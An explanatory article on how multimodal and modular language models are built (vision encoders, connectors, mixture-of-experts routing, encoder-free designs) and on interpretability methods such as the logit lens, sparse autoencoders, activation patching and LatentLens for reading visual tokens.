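# Multimodal and Modular Language Models, and Whether Modularity Makes Them Easier to Interpret

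## Modules, functions and what it takes to explain a component

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Engineers now routinely build these models out of parts. A vision-language model joins a text model to an encoder that processes images. Other systems let the model call outside programs, such as a calculator or a search engine. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks (the experts), and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. Some groups train modules separately and combine them later. A module in this sense is any part of a system with its own parameters or code and a defined input and output.

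Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, and models built from parts seem easier to explain. If a system has a vision part and a language part, for example, researchers might be able to explain a mistake by identifying which part caused it. Whether this works depends on how the parts exchange information, and the parts inside a language model mostly exchange it through one shared structure.

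### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or (in large models) thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun "it" stands for. The feed-forward block works on each position by itself, and often supplies stored facts. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it on. Leaving out a normalisation step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, also do, one layer comes to this:

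x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Over the whole depth of the model the additions pile up into a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + attention₁ + feed-forward₁ + attention₂ + feed-forward₂ + …

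The model scores each candidate next word by multiplying the final vector by an output matrix, so the score also splits into a sum, with one term per block. Leaving out normalisation matters little here because, for a fixed input, it roughly rescales all the terms by a common factor (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). One can therefore calculate how much the feed-forward block in layer 17, for example, changed the score for "Paris". Much of attribution, which means assigning an output to the components that produced it, starts from this sum.

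The number is easy to overinterpret. A short undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that the stream is linear only in the contributions that the blocks have already made. Changing an early contribution changes the input to every later block, and because those blocks are non-linear, their outputs change by no simple rule. The note adds that even a network without a residual stream is "linear" in the same sense, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on all the others.

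A component's direct effect can differ from its total effect. Suppose the stream holds a single number, starting at 1. Block A adds 2, which makes 3. Block B adds twice the amount by which its input exceeds 2, so it adds 2, and the result is 5. A's direct effect is the 2 it adds. If A is removed, block B receives 1 and adds nothing, so the result falls by 4, to 1. That 4 is A's total effect, which includes what A caused B to add. Reporting one of these figures without specifying which effect it measures does not explain much about A.

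The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have fed into the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and as many neurons again take their input from it afterwards. They expected such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret. Modular designs can have the same bottleneck. A mixture-of-experts layer, for instance, replaces an ordinary feed-forward block but adds its output to the same stream.

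### Structure without function

A system can be modular in structure, in function, or in both. It is structurally modular if someone built or wired it as separate parts, and functionally modular if different parts do different jobs, however they are wired. A car is modular in both senses because an engineer assigned each part its job. A neural network learns its division of labour during training, and that division may not match the parts its designers built.

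Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built about the simplest system in which to see this. Two small networks of 25 neurons each receive an image of a handwritten digit, one digit per network. The pair must output one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. A tidy solution exists: each network recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman then varied p, the fraction of possible links between the two networks that actually exist. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, follows directly from it:

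Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when nothing links the two networks. To measure function, the researchers checked how well each network's internal state revealed each digit, how much performance fell when they silenced one network, and how similar a network's state stayed when only one digit changed. Even with Q above 0.4, when fewer than one in nine of the possible links between the networks were present, the networks specialised only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only when Q was close to 0.5. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used 100 neurons per network and a slightly different set of measures. In that version, networks with a Q of 0.35 showed little or no specialisation, and two of the three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded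 0.49, with under 1% of the possible links between the networks present.

The diagram shows two modules, but the work of recognising the digits is spread across both. Specialisation did increase when the networks were small, when each had its own input, and when the two inputs came from different datasets (digits for one, letters for the other). Béna and Goodman compare this last condition to combining sound and vision. The result is mildly encouraging for models that pair an image encoder with a text model, though networks of 25 neurons are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. Conversely, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that functional modules can lie in combinations of neurons, where examining individual units would miss them.

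### Tools for looking inside

The single neuron is the natural place to start an explanation, but it is usually a poor unit to explain because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report the same of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, and cite evidence that some representations span several layers. They conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components, which casts doubt on the hope that adding more components will make networks easier to interpret.

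The favoured explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model can store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

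Researchers have a few standard tools for overcoming this problem, and the important difference is whether the researcher only observes the network or also interferes with it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, so the result shows only correlation.

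The logit lens multiplies the vector at a middle layer by the output matrix, as if the model stopped there, to produce a ranking of words. This captures the vector's direct effect on the output but leaves out anything later layers would have done with it. In the toy case above, it would have found A's direct effect of 2 and missed the 4.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as the sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, with each feature ideally standing for one concept. People label features by looking at the inputs that activate them, so the labels are correlational until someone alters a feature and observes the effect on the output. The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted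 text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces the activation of a chosen component with the one recorded on another prompt:

effect = score on the normal run − score on the patched run

A researcher can run a model on "The capital of France is" and replace one component's activation with its activation from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. This method cannot detect information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

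Ablation removes or neutralises a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measures what fails. Patching and ablation both give causal evidence, but they can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the component.

### Two positions

Several groups have proposed modular design to get around these difficulties. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) presented training methods that make small networks form clusters with little loss of accuracy, in the hope that engineers could then interpret the clusters. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, argued that functional modules would be a better unit of explanation than neurons, because neurons are too numerous and too rarely meaningful alone. They trained small networks to steer an agent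 around a grid while penalising long connections between neurons. Separate modules formed for movement along each axis, though performance fell moderately, and the researchers confirmed what the modules did by editing the weights.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit modules in language models in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A routing mechanism selects which modules process an input, which leaves a traceable path. Sharkey and colleagues consider mixture of experts a plausible route to interpretability because each expert might become interpretable by itself if there are enough experts and few enough are active at a time. This work shares the view that separate parts allow researchers to assign functions to components.

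The opposing view is that modularity moves the unexplained computation into the connector (the small network that maps an image encoder's output into the language model's input space), the router, the layers that all inputs share, or the decision to call a tool. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from advocates of modularity. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually tune routers to spread work evenly over the experts, regardless of meaning, and that sparsity does not guarantee features that people can understand. In one of Soligo and colleagues' grid tasks, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and both modules kept using the input that identified the key, however strongly training pushed them to separate.

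Making one component easier to interpret can move the difficulty to another, as happened with the SoLU activation function. It gave neurons that responded to fewer unrelated concepts, but the main limitation Barez and colleagues list is that superposition passed through the layer normalisation instead. Modules that depend on each other pose a related problem. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that ordinary dense training produced specialised modules that had co-adapted and relied on each other, while sparse training produced modules that could work alone.

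Both camps agree that an image encoder processes images. They disagree only about how much a component's label leaves unexplained. For example, if a model calls a calculator to multiply two numbers, the call fully explains why the answer is correct, but not why the model used the calculator for this question and guessed on the previous one.

### Four tests

That dispute can only be settled separately for each design, mainly by asking four questions. These draw on Barez and colleagues' criteria for causal explanations and on properties that Béna and Goodman take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules.

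A component may not do what its label says. For example, an expert that activates on Python code may be responding to indentation. Researchers can test this with inputs that fit only one description, such as indented poetry. A stronger check is whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour. This check leaves the component running, replaces everything outside it with activations from a reference input, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. An explanation that passes is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

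One test of whether a component serves a particular function is whether removing it harms that function and little else. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost when the component is removed. Specificity is the component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. Suppose removing a "French" expert cuts accuracy on French from 80% to 20%, on Spanish by 50 points and on arithmetic by 10. Necessity is 0.75, which suggests a French expert, but specificity is 60/120, or 0.5, and the large loss on Spanish suggests the component may be closer to an expert in Romance languages. The test also needs a baseline, since removing a random component of the same size will do some harm.

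*Can another component compensate?* A component compensates when it takes over the work of another that researchers have removed or weakened. In the earlier one-number stream, the number starts at 1 and block A adds 2. Block B now raises any input below 3 to 3. With A present, the result is 3 and B adds nothing. Without A, B adds 2 and the result is still 3. Ablating A would therefore suggest that it has no effect, although it adds the full 2 whenever it is present. In real models, researchers call this the hydra effect. Such redundancy is one reason why it is hard to establish that a component is strictly necessary, and why a circuit (a set of connected components that researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour) typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

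*Can people read what passes between components?* A call to a search engine is plain text that anyone can read, but a connector passes vectors, which take a probe, a logit lens or a sparse autoencoder to decipher, each of which has limits. The amount of information passed also matters. In Béna and Goodman's task, one bit in each direction was enough, and the networks became entangled when the wiring between them allowed much more.

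## How a vision encoder is joined to a language model

The vision part of a vision-language model passes a large amount of data to the language part. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, this is about 2.4 million numbers per image. LLaVA-1.5 is simple enough to follow from the pixels to the answer, and most other designs change only one or two of its steps.

### From pixels to an answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which uses a small connector to join a vision encoder called CLIP to a language model called Vicuna. Vicuna has 7 billion parameters in one version of LLaVA-1.5 and 13 billion in another.

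The encoder, CLIP, cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into square patches 14 pixels wide, 24 along each side and 576 in all. *Imp* (2024), a paper on smaller models of the same type, gives the same count. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. CLIP is a transformer with about 0.3 billion parameters and, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), 24 layers. Its attention blocks combine information across patches, so each patch's output vector also reflects the rest of the picture. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, so language had shaped its output before anyone attached it to a language model.

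The encoder's vectors are too short for Vicuna, whose word vectors have 4,096 numbers each. The connector converts them. In the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single trained matrix W:

H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g is the encoder, Z is the set of vectors it produces, and H is the set of visual tokens, the vectors that the language model will process alongside words. LLaVA-1.5 has two matrices with a non-linear function, GELU, between them:

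H = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · Z)

*OnceSelect* (2026) gives the connector's input and output sizes as 1,024 and 4,096. If the middle layer is also 4,096 wide, W₁ has 4.2 million parameters and W₂ has 16.8 million, for a total of 21 million, or 0.3% of the language model. The connector converts each patch's vector separately, so the encoder before it or the language model after it has to compute anything that depends on several patches, such as the shape of a large object.

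The 576 visual tokens then join the question's tokens in a single sequence. Each visual token has its own residual stream and passes through the same 32 layers as the text tokens. A token in Vicuna can attend only to tokens before it, so if the image comes first, the visual tokens cannot receive information from the question. The question and answer tokens receive information from the image only through attention. The model then produces its answer one token at a time.

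Models that take audio usually connect it in the same way. An encoder turns short slices of sound into vectors, and a connector maps them to the width of the language model. Some models instead convert sound into discrete codes and treat those as extra vocabulary.

The vision encoder and the language model are separate components, but performance on image tasks depends on both. Liu and colleagues improved LLaVA one change at a time and tracked its score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of conversations about images. The two-layer connector raised the score from 26.3 to 27.8. Switching to the higher-resolution encoder left it almost unchanged (30.8 before, 30.3 after). The largest gain, from 31.1 to 36.1, came from replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with the larger one while keeping the same encoder.

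### What training changes

LLaVA's training loss covers only the words of the answer:

loss = − Σ log p(answer token | image, instruction, earlier answer tokens)

If the correct next word is "red", it adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The loss has no term for the visual tokens themselves. Training adjusts them only through their effect on the words that follow, so a visual token need not describe its patch in a form people could read.

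Training has two stages, and the encoder stays frozen in both. The first stage trains only the connector, which Liu and colleagues compare to training an image tokenizer to suit an existing language model. The second trains the connector and the language model together. LLaVA-1.5 uses 558,000 image-text pairs for the first stage and 665,000 examples of instructions and answers for the second.

The finished model therefore contains the original CLIP but not the original Vicuna. *VILA* (2023) compared training only the projection, with the language model frozen, to training both. When only the projection was trained, image and text vectors became similar only in the shallow layers. Training the language model too extended the similarity to deeper layers and made the model better at learning from examples in its prompt. Part of the join between vision and language is thus spread through the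 language model's weights, so inspecting only the connector would miss it.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) argues that freezing the encoder also limits what the combined system can do, because the encoder never adapts to the language task. Some developers now train the encoder. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model that keeps a simple linear connector but leaves the encoder unfrozen throughout training, so that it can learn visual material specific to Korea. The model has the same basic layout as LLaVA, but training can change both the encoder and the language model.

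### Three other places for the boundary

*Added cross-attention layers* keep the image out of the word sequence. Flamingo, a model from 2022, is the best-known example. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes it as inserting gated cross-attention between a frozen vision encoder and a language model. In such a layer, each word's vector x retrieves information from the image vectors Z, and a trained gate g controls how much of it enters the residual stream:

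x′ = x + g · CrossAttention(x, Z)

When the gate is zero, the layer adds nothing and the original text model is unchanged. The boundary between the vision encoder and the text model lies in the inserted layers, and it remains after training if the developers keep both models frozen. Attribution is easiest in this design of the four, because all visual information enters the text model through a known set of terms. A researcher can calculate the direct effect of each term, though its total effect is harder to establish.

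Cross-attention did not do well in an early comparison. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters outperformed IDEFICS, a Flamingo-like model that uses cross-attention and has 80 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.3 to 54.5 on the general benchmark MMBench and 58.2 to 30.9 on questions about text in images. The two models also differed in training data and image size, so cross-attention itself may not be the cause.

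*More Than Seeing* (2026) defines *joint training from the start* as training one model from scratch on interleaved images and text, again with a loss on text tokens only. This replaces joining parts that are already trained. The purest version has no encoder. A single linear layer converts the raw pixels of each patch to the model's width, and the layers that process text also do the work an encoder would have done. This version therefore starts training with almost no boundary between vision and language to preserve.

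People often call this "early fusion", but the term has two meanings. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use it for models without an encoder, and "late fusion" for models with one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, uses it to describe when images first appear in training. Kimi K2.5 has a separate encoder, a connector and a mixture-of-experts language model, much like a larger LLaVA, but the encoder and the language model train together. Its developers compared schedules with the same total amounts of text and image data. Mixing in 10% image data from the start gave scores of 43.8 on visual reasoning and 65.7 on reading text in images. Waiting until 80% of the way through training, then using half images and half text, gave 39.0 and 61.5. In this kind of early fusion, the encoder and language model remain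 structurally separate but have adapted to each other over trillions of tokens.

*Separate parameters for each modality* put the boundary between text and images inside the transformer. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives text and image tokens separate feed-forward networks, attention matrices and normalisation in every layer, while attention still runs over the whole sequence. In a setting where the model also generated images, a 7-billion-parameter version matched an ordinary model's image performance while using a third of the computation.

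Training can't remove this boundary between image weights and text weights, because a token's type determines which weights process it. But attention moves information between tokens in every block. Once an answer token has received information from the image, the text weights process that information from then on. The name "text weights" therefore describes only which tokens they process, not how much visual reasoning they do.

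### What current models use

Most models with published designs still have an encoder. *Youtu-VL 2.0* lists several from 2026. Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch by next-word prediction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a dedicated encoder trained jointly with a mixture-of-experts model, and Muse Glimmer pairs a perception encoder with a dense model (one in which every token passes through all the parameters). The Youtu-VL 2.0 model combines two of the designs, using a pretrained encoder from Qwen3-VL and dividing capacity between modalities inside the language model.

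The vision encoder can be a very small part of the model. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, the encoder has 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one in 7,000.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a general shift from joining already trained parts to early fusion, citing Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini. Early fusion does not require giving up the encoder, since Kimi K2.5 uses it and still has one. A few recent models have no encoder, including Gemma 4 12B Unified and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. But Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder of 292 million parameters, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026).

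### Does the separate encoder matter?

The evidence conflicts on whether a separate vision encoder improves performance. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch and found that those with and without an encoder reached about the same loss with the same amount of training computation. Models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and needed less memory.

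Brown and colleagues disagree. They point out that a typical encoder brings three advantages at once: knowledge from its earlier training, parameters that only image tokens use, and a position ahead of the language model. They trained models that differed in one of these at a time, and counted the computation used in every training stage. An encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as a pretrained one, so earlier training mattered little. Models without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to reach the same score on questions about images.

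The most informative part of the study tested different placements of the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters relative to a 28-layer language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages at equal computation, first for all visual questions and then for questions about charts and text in images.

| Where the extra 0.4 billion parameters go | Tokens that use them | All visual questions | Charts and text |
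|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | Image | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| No extra parameters | – | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Wider and deeper language model | All | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| Extra branch in layers 1–8 | All | 42.3 | 30.8 |
| Extra branch in layers 1–8 | Image | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Extra branch in layers 21–28 | Image | 35.1 | 23.3 |

A separate encoder is therefore unnecessary, provided that image tokens have parameters of their own early in the model. For each token, the feed-forward step in those layers becomes

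x′ = x + F(x) + m · V(x)

where F is the shared network, V is the vision-only branch, and m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text (normalisation left out). With text alone, the branch never runs. Extending the separation further did not help. When Brown and colleagues added images to an already trained text model, giving image tokens their own copy of every layer worked less well than copying only the first eight.

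Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons why Shukor and colleagues found no gap. The encoder's learning rate may have been too low in the earlier study, and that study averaged the loss over captions, mixed documents and plain text, which hid the difference in vision. The second reason is more convincing, because the gap appeared in Brown and colleagues' own experiments when they measured the loss on captions alone.

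Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, expect the gap to close. They compared mixture-of-experts models of 11 sizes, with and without a pretrained encoder. Those without one needed more computation throughout but improved faster as computation grew, and the fitted curves, when extrapolated, cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Brown and colleagues, however, still found a gap in models trained with up to 2.9 × 10²² operations. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Brown and colleagues measured answers to questions, while Chen and colleagues measured loss. Brown and colleagues also trained small models on unusually large amounts of data, and Chen and colleagues expect the crossing to come later under those conditions. Both studies found that models without an encoder have particular trouble with text in images.

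The more important finding for interpretability is that the language model's early layers take over visual encoding when there is no separate encoder. Chen and colleagues measured how far each layer moves a token's vector from its starting value. Without an encoder, image tokens changed much earlier in the language model, while text tokens behaved almost the same in both designs. Brown and colleagues saw a related pattern. Their model without an encoder kept rewriting image tokens through layers 4 to 13, all shared with text, whereas their model with vision-only branches did most of this in its first eight layers. Both models develop a stage of visual processing, but only in the one with vision-only branches can a researcher identify that stage's parameters in advance.

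This stage also appears rather suddenly. In an 8-billion-parameter model without an encoder, the loss on image data fell slowly, then dropped sharply. During that drop, the share of attention going to visual tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 to 0.645. Chen and colleagues hypothesize, from the form of the loss, that the model learns to represent visual tokens only when text tokens attend to them, but that attending to them does little to lower the loss until they carry useful information.

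### Do experts divide by modality?

Mixture-of-experts models allow a further test, because their designers don't have to set aside any parameters for images. If they don't, any division between text and images has to emerge in training.

It does emerge, at least in part. Shukor and colleagues examined a model without an encoder that had eight experts per layer and sent each token to one of them. They scored each layer by the average over its experts of

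1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of image tokens among those an expert receives. An expert with equal numbers of image and text tokens scores 0, one with 90% image tokens scores 0.53, and one with a single type scores 1. Scores were highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. The middle layers, where experts handled more of a mixture, are also where one would expect more abstract content that pictures and words can share.

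Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found a division between text and vision experts in a larger model with 256 experts per layer, 16 of which process each token. Most experts mainly served text, even though training penalized uneven use. Early layers had mostly text experts, and later layers had more vision and mixed experts. Shukor and colleagues instead saw experts separate again in the last layers. Unlike Shukor and colleagues' model, this one generates images as well as text, and it receives images through a frozen encoder, which does much of the early visual processing before the first expert runs.

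The model used largely the same vision experts to interpret images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

Removing the encoder seems to sharpen the division. Chen and colleagues found that image tokens concentrated on fewer experts in models without an encoder, while the routing of text hardly changed. They read this as a sign that some experts take over the encoder's role, which fits their other results. But all of these measurements only count which tokens reach each expert. An expert that receives only image tokens might be responding to the typical size of their vectors or their position at the start of the input, rather than to their content, and the counts would be the same.

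Developers could avoid the uncertainty by assigning experts to modalities in advance, but this appears to reduce performance. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, learned routing consistently beat a fixed rule that sent image tokens to one set of experts and text tokens to another. Tong and colleagues got better text prediction and images from learned experts than from a mixture-of-transformers model trained with the same amount of computation. Some of that advantage may come from size, because the comparison did not equalise total parameters, which a mixture of experts can increase with little extra computation. A compromise that added one permanently active expert for each modality to the learned ones gave the best results of the three arrangements Tong and colleagues tested, though by less than 1% on their main measure of text prediction.

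## What image tokens encode inside the language model

Knowing which expert processes an image token does not reveal what the token contains. LLaVA's training loss covers only the words of the answer, so its visual tokens need not be readable. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) took it as established that a connector's outputs mean nothing when decoded as words. It applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 and found that the tokens became more readable in later layers. More recent work suggests that most are readable from the start when compared with a suitable reference.

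### Three ways to read a visual token

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common methods for interpreting an image token share one procedure. They score the token's vector h against a large set of reference vectors, each with a description, and report the descriptions with the highest scores. The methods differ only in their reference vectors and scoring rule.

The simplest reading uses the language model's input embeddings, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The score is the cosine similarity

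cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

where r is a reference vector. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The comparison seems natural, because the connector delivers visual tokens to the place where these vectors normally enter. But the table holds words before any context has acted on them, so "bank" has the same vector for rivers and for money.

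The logit lens instead uses the output matrix, which predicts the next word, and the next word does not always describe the current one. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which continue the word rather than describe it. *PatchLens* (2026) also notes that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked word. Preprocessing also affects the results. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the logit lens decoded some patches as punctuation and articles in layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, patches decoded as "bench" and "refrigerator".

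Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, replaces the fixed tables with vectors of words in real sentences. The researchers ran almost three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. To interpret a visual token, they find the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. The closest might be the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which by the middle layers also reflects the tower and the gold. A match can come from any of the eight layers, regardless of the visual token's layer.

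### How many tokens are readable

Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B). They trained only the connector, on about 96,000 captioned images. Because the language models stayed frozen, any resemblance between image tokens and text in these nine models has to come from the encoder and the connector. They also studied six ready-made models, for a total of 15, including LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was not kept frozen.

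For each patch, OpenAI's GPT-5 received the five best-matching words and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of the words related to the picture. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

The results by layer are more informative than the averages. In the controlled pairs, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across the layers. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers and, in the OLMo pairs, climbed to between 60% and 80% near the end. Much of that rise occurs because the logit lens suits late layers better than early ones, but someone using it alone would conclude that visual tokens acquire meaning inside the language model.

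The 68% depends on the judge, however. Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5 against 1,020 annotations of their own and found 84.4% agreement. Their agreement statistic, Cohen's κ, subtracts the agreement p that chance would produce, here about 51%:

κ = (0.844 − p) / (1 − p) = 0.68

That is good evidence that GPT-5 applies the rule much as people do, but not that the rule is strict. Of the accepted matches, 65% named something visible in the boxed region, 19% a related idea, and 16% something elsewhere in the image.

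*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also compared visual tokens with input embeddings, but applied a stricter rule: the exact label of the object at that spot had to be among the five nearest words. Only about 2% of the tokens on labelled objects passed at the input, and about 10% after the seventh layer. A token from a patch of zebra would fail this test if its nearest words included "stripes" but not "zebra", although it would pass GPT-5's test.

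Krojer and colleagues also retrained the OLMo and CLIP pair under different conditions, which helps to show what a given score is worth.

| Change to training | Interpretable tokens | Top-five words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| New random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Connector reduced to one matrix | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
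| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1% | 0.0 |

In the last row, the model learned only to output whether an object was in the top or bottom of the image. Its tokens still scored 38%, based on a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". So a fair number of tokens can pass even if no word specifically describes their patch. Changing only the random seed also replaced half of the top five words, though mostly with similar ones, so the descriptions are not unique.

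A November 2026 update to the paper also found that, in some ready-made models, a few stored word vectors were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. These "hubs" had made the tokens look less interpretable than they were. Rescaling every dimension removed the hubs. The share of interpretable tokens then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers in the three models with the largest dips, two of which had previously averaged only 33 to 35%.

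### Why visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens also shows which layer's text vectors a visual token most resembles. Visual tokens at the input usually resemble text vectors from later layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest text vectors came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six off-the-shelf models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4.

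This is probably because a visual token already contains context when it enters the language model, since the encoder has combined it with information from other patches. In the controlled pairs, its cosine similarity to its starting vector often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. A text token starts without context and changes quickly, and its similarity to its starting vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4.

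The length of visual token vectors contributes to this stability. They are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors. Each block normalises its input, so it does not add more to a longer vector. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees.

If the early layers change visual tokens so little, a model should still work when the tokens skip those layers. Fan and colleagues tested this by retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens entered at a later layer. Entry at layer 5 gave an average benchmark score of 53.3, against 52.7 for the ordinary model, and entry at layer 10 gave 51.3. This supports the Mid-Layer Leap without relying on nearest neighbours or a judge.

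Other methods give different results for the layer at which images and text align. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, ran visual tokens through sparse autoencoders trained on text, again with a frozen language model, and found that visual and text representations converge only in the middle to later layers. The Mid-Layer Leap could explain the delay. A sparse autoencoder for layer 2 has learned the features of text at layer 2, so it would fit badly if the visual tokens there resemble text at layer 8. The delay may also depend on the model, since *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that it does not occur in every language model.

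Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, went from words to images. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3, then adjusted a plain grey image until its vector at that layer pointed the same way. They then asked GPT-5 to identify the picture. For layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. But it was given the category as a hint, and guessing among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. The method can demonstrate alignment but can't rule it out, because an unrecognisable picture may only mean that the search failed.

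### An encoder that never saw text

CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions, so their tokens might resemble words for that reason alone. DINOv2 allows a test of this because, as *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) explains, it learns from images alone. A student network is trained to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive differently altered copies of the same image. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions.

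DINOv2's tokens were just as readable. With Llama 3, 77% of them were interpretable using LatentLens, compared with 62% for SigLIP. An encoder evidently does not need to be trained on text for its tokens to end up near words. The connector did learn from captions, though, and the "top or bottom" experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. Even so, the tokens need surprisingly little translation. The connector in these pairs has three layers, and for CLIP a single matrix did as well.

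One explanation is that networks trained separately on images and on text arrange the same things in similar ways. The strong form of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that better models converge on a shared representation. Recent tests have weakened the case for it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the tendency of more capable language models to align better with DINOv2 was much weaker with a million samples than with about a thousand. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, after correcting for network width and depth, the overall geometry of vision and language models looked much less alike, but the models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours. LatentLens finds neighbours, so its results need only this weaker kind of agreement.

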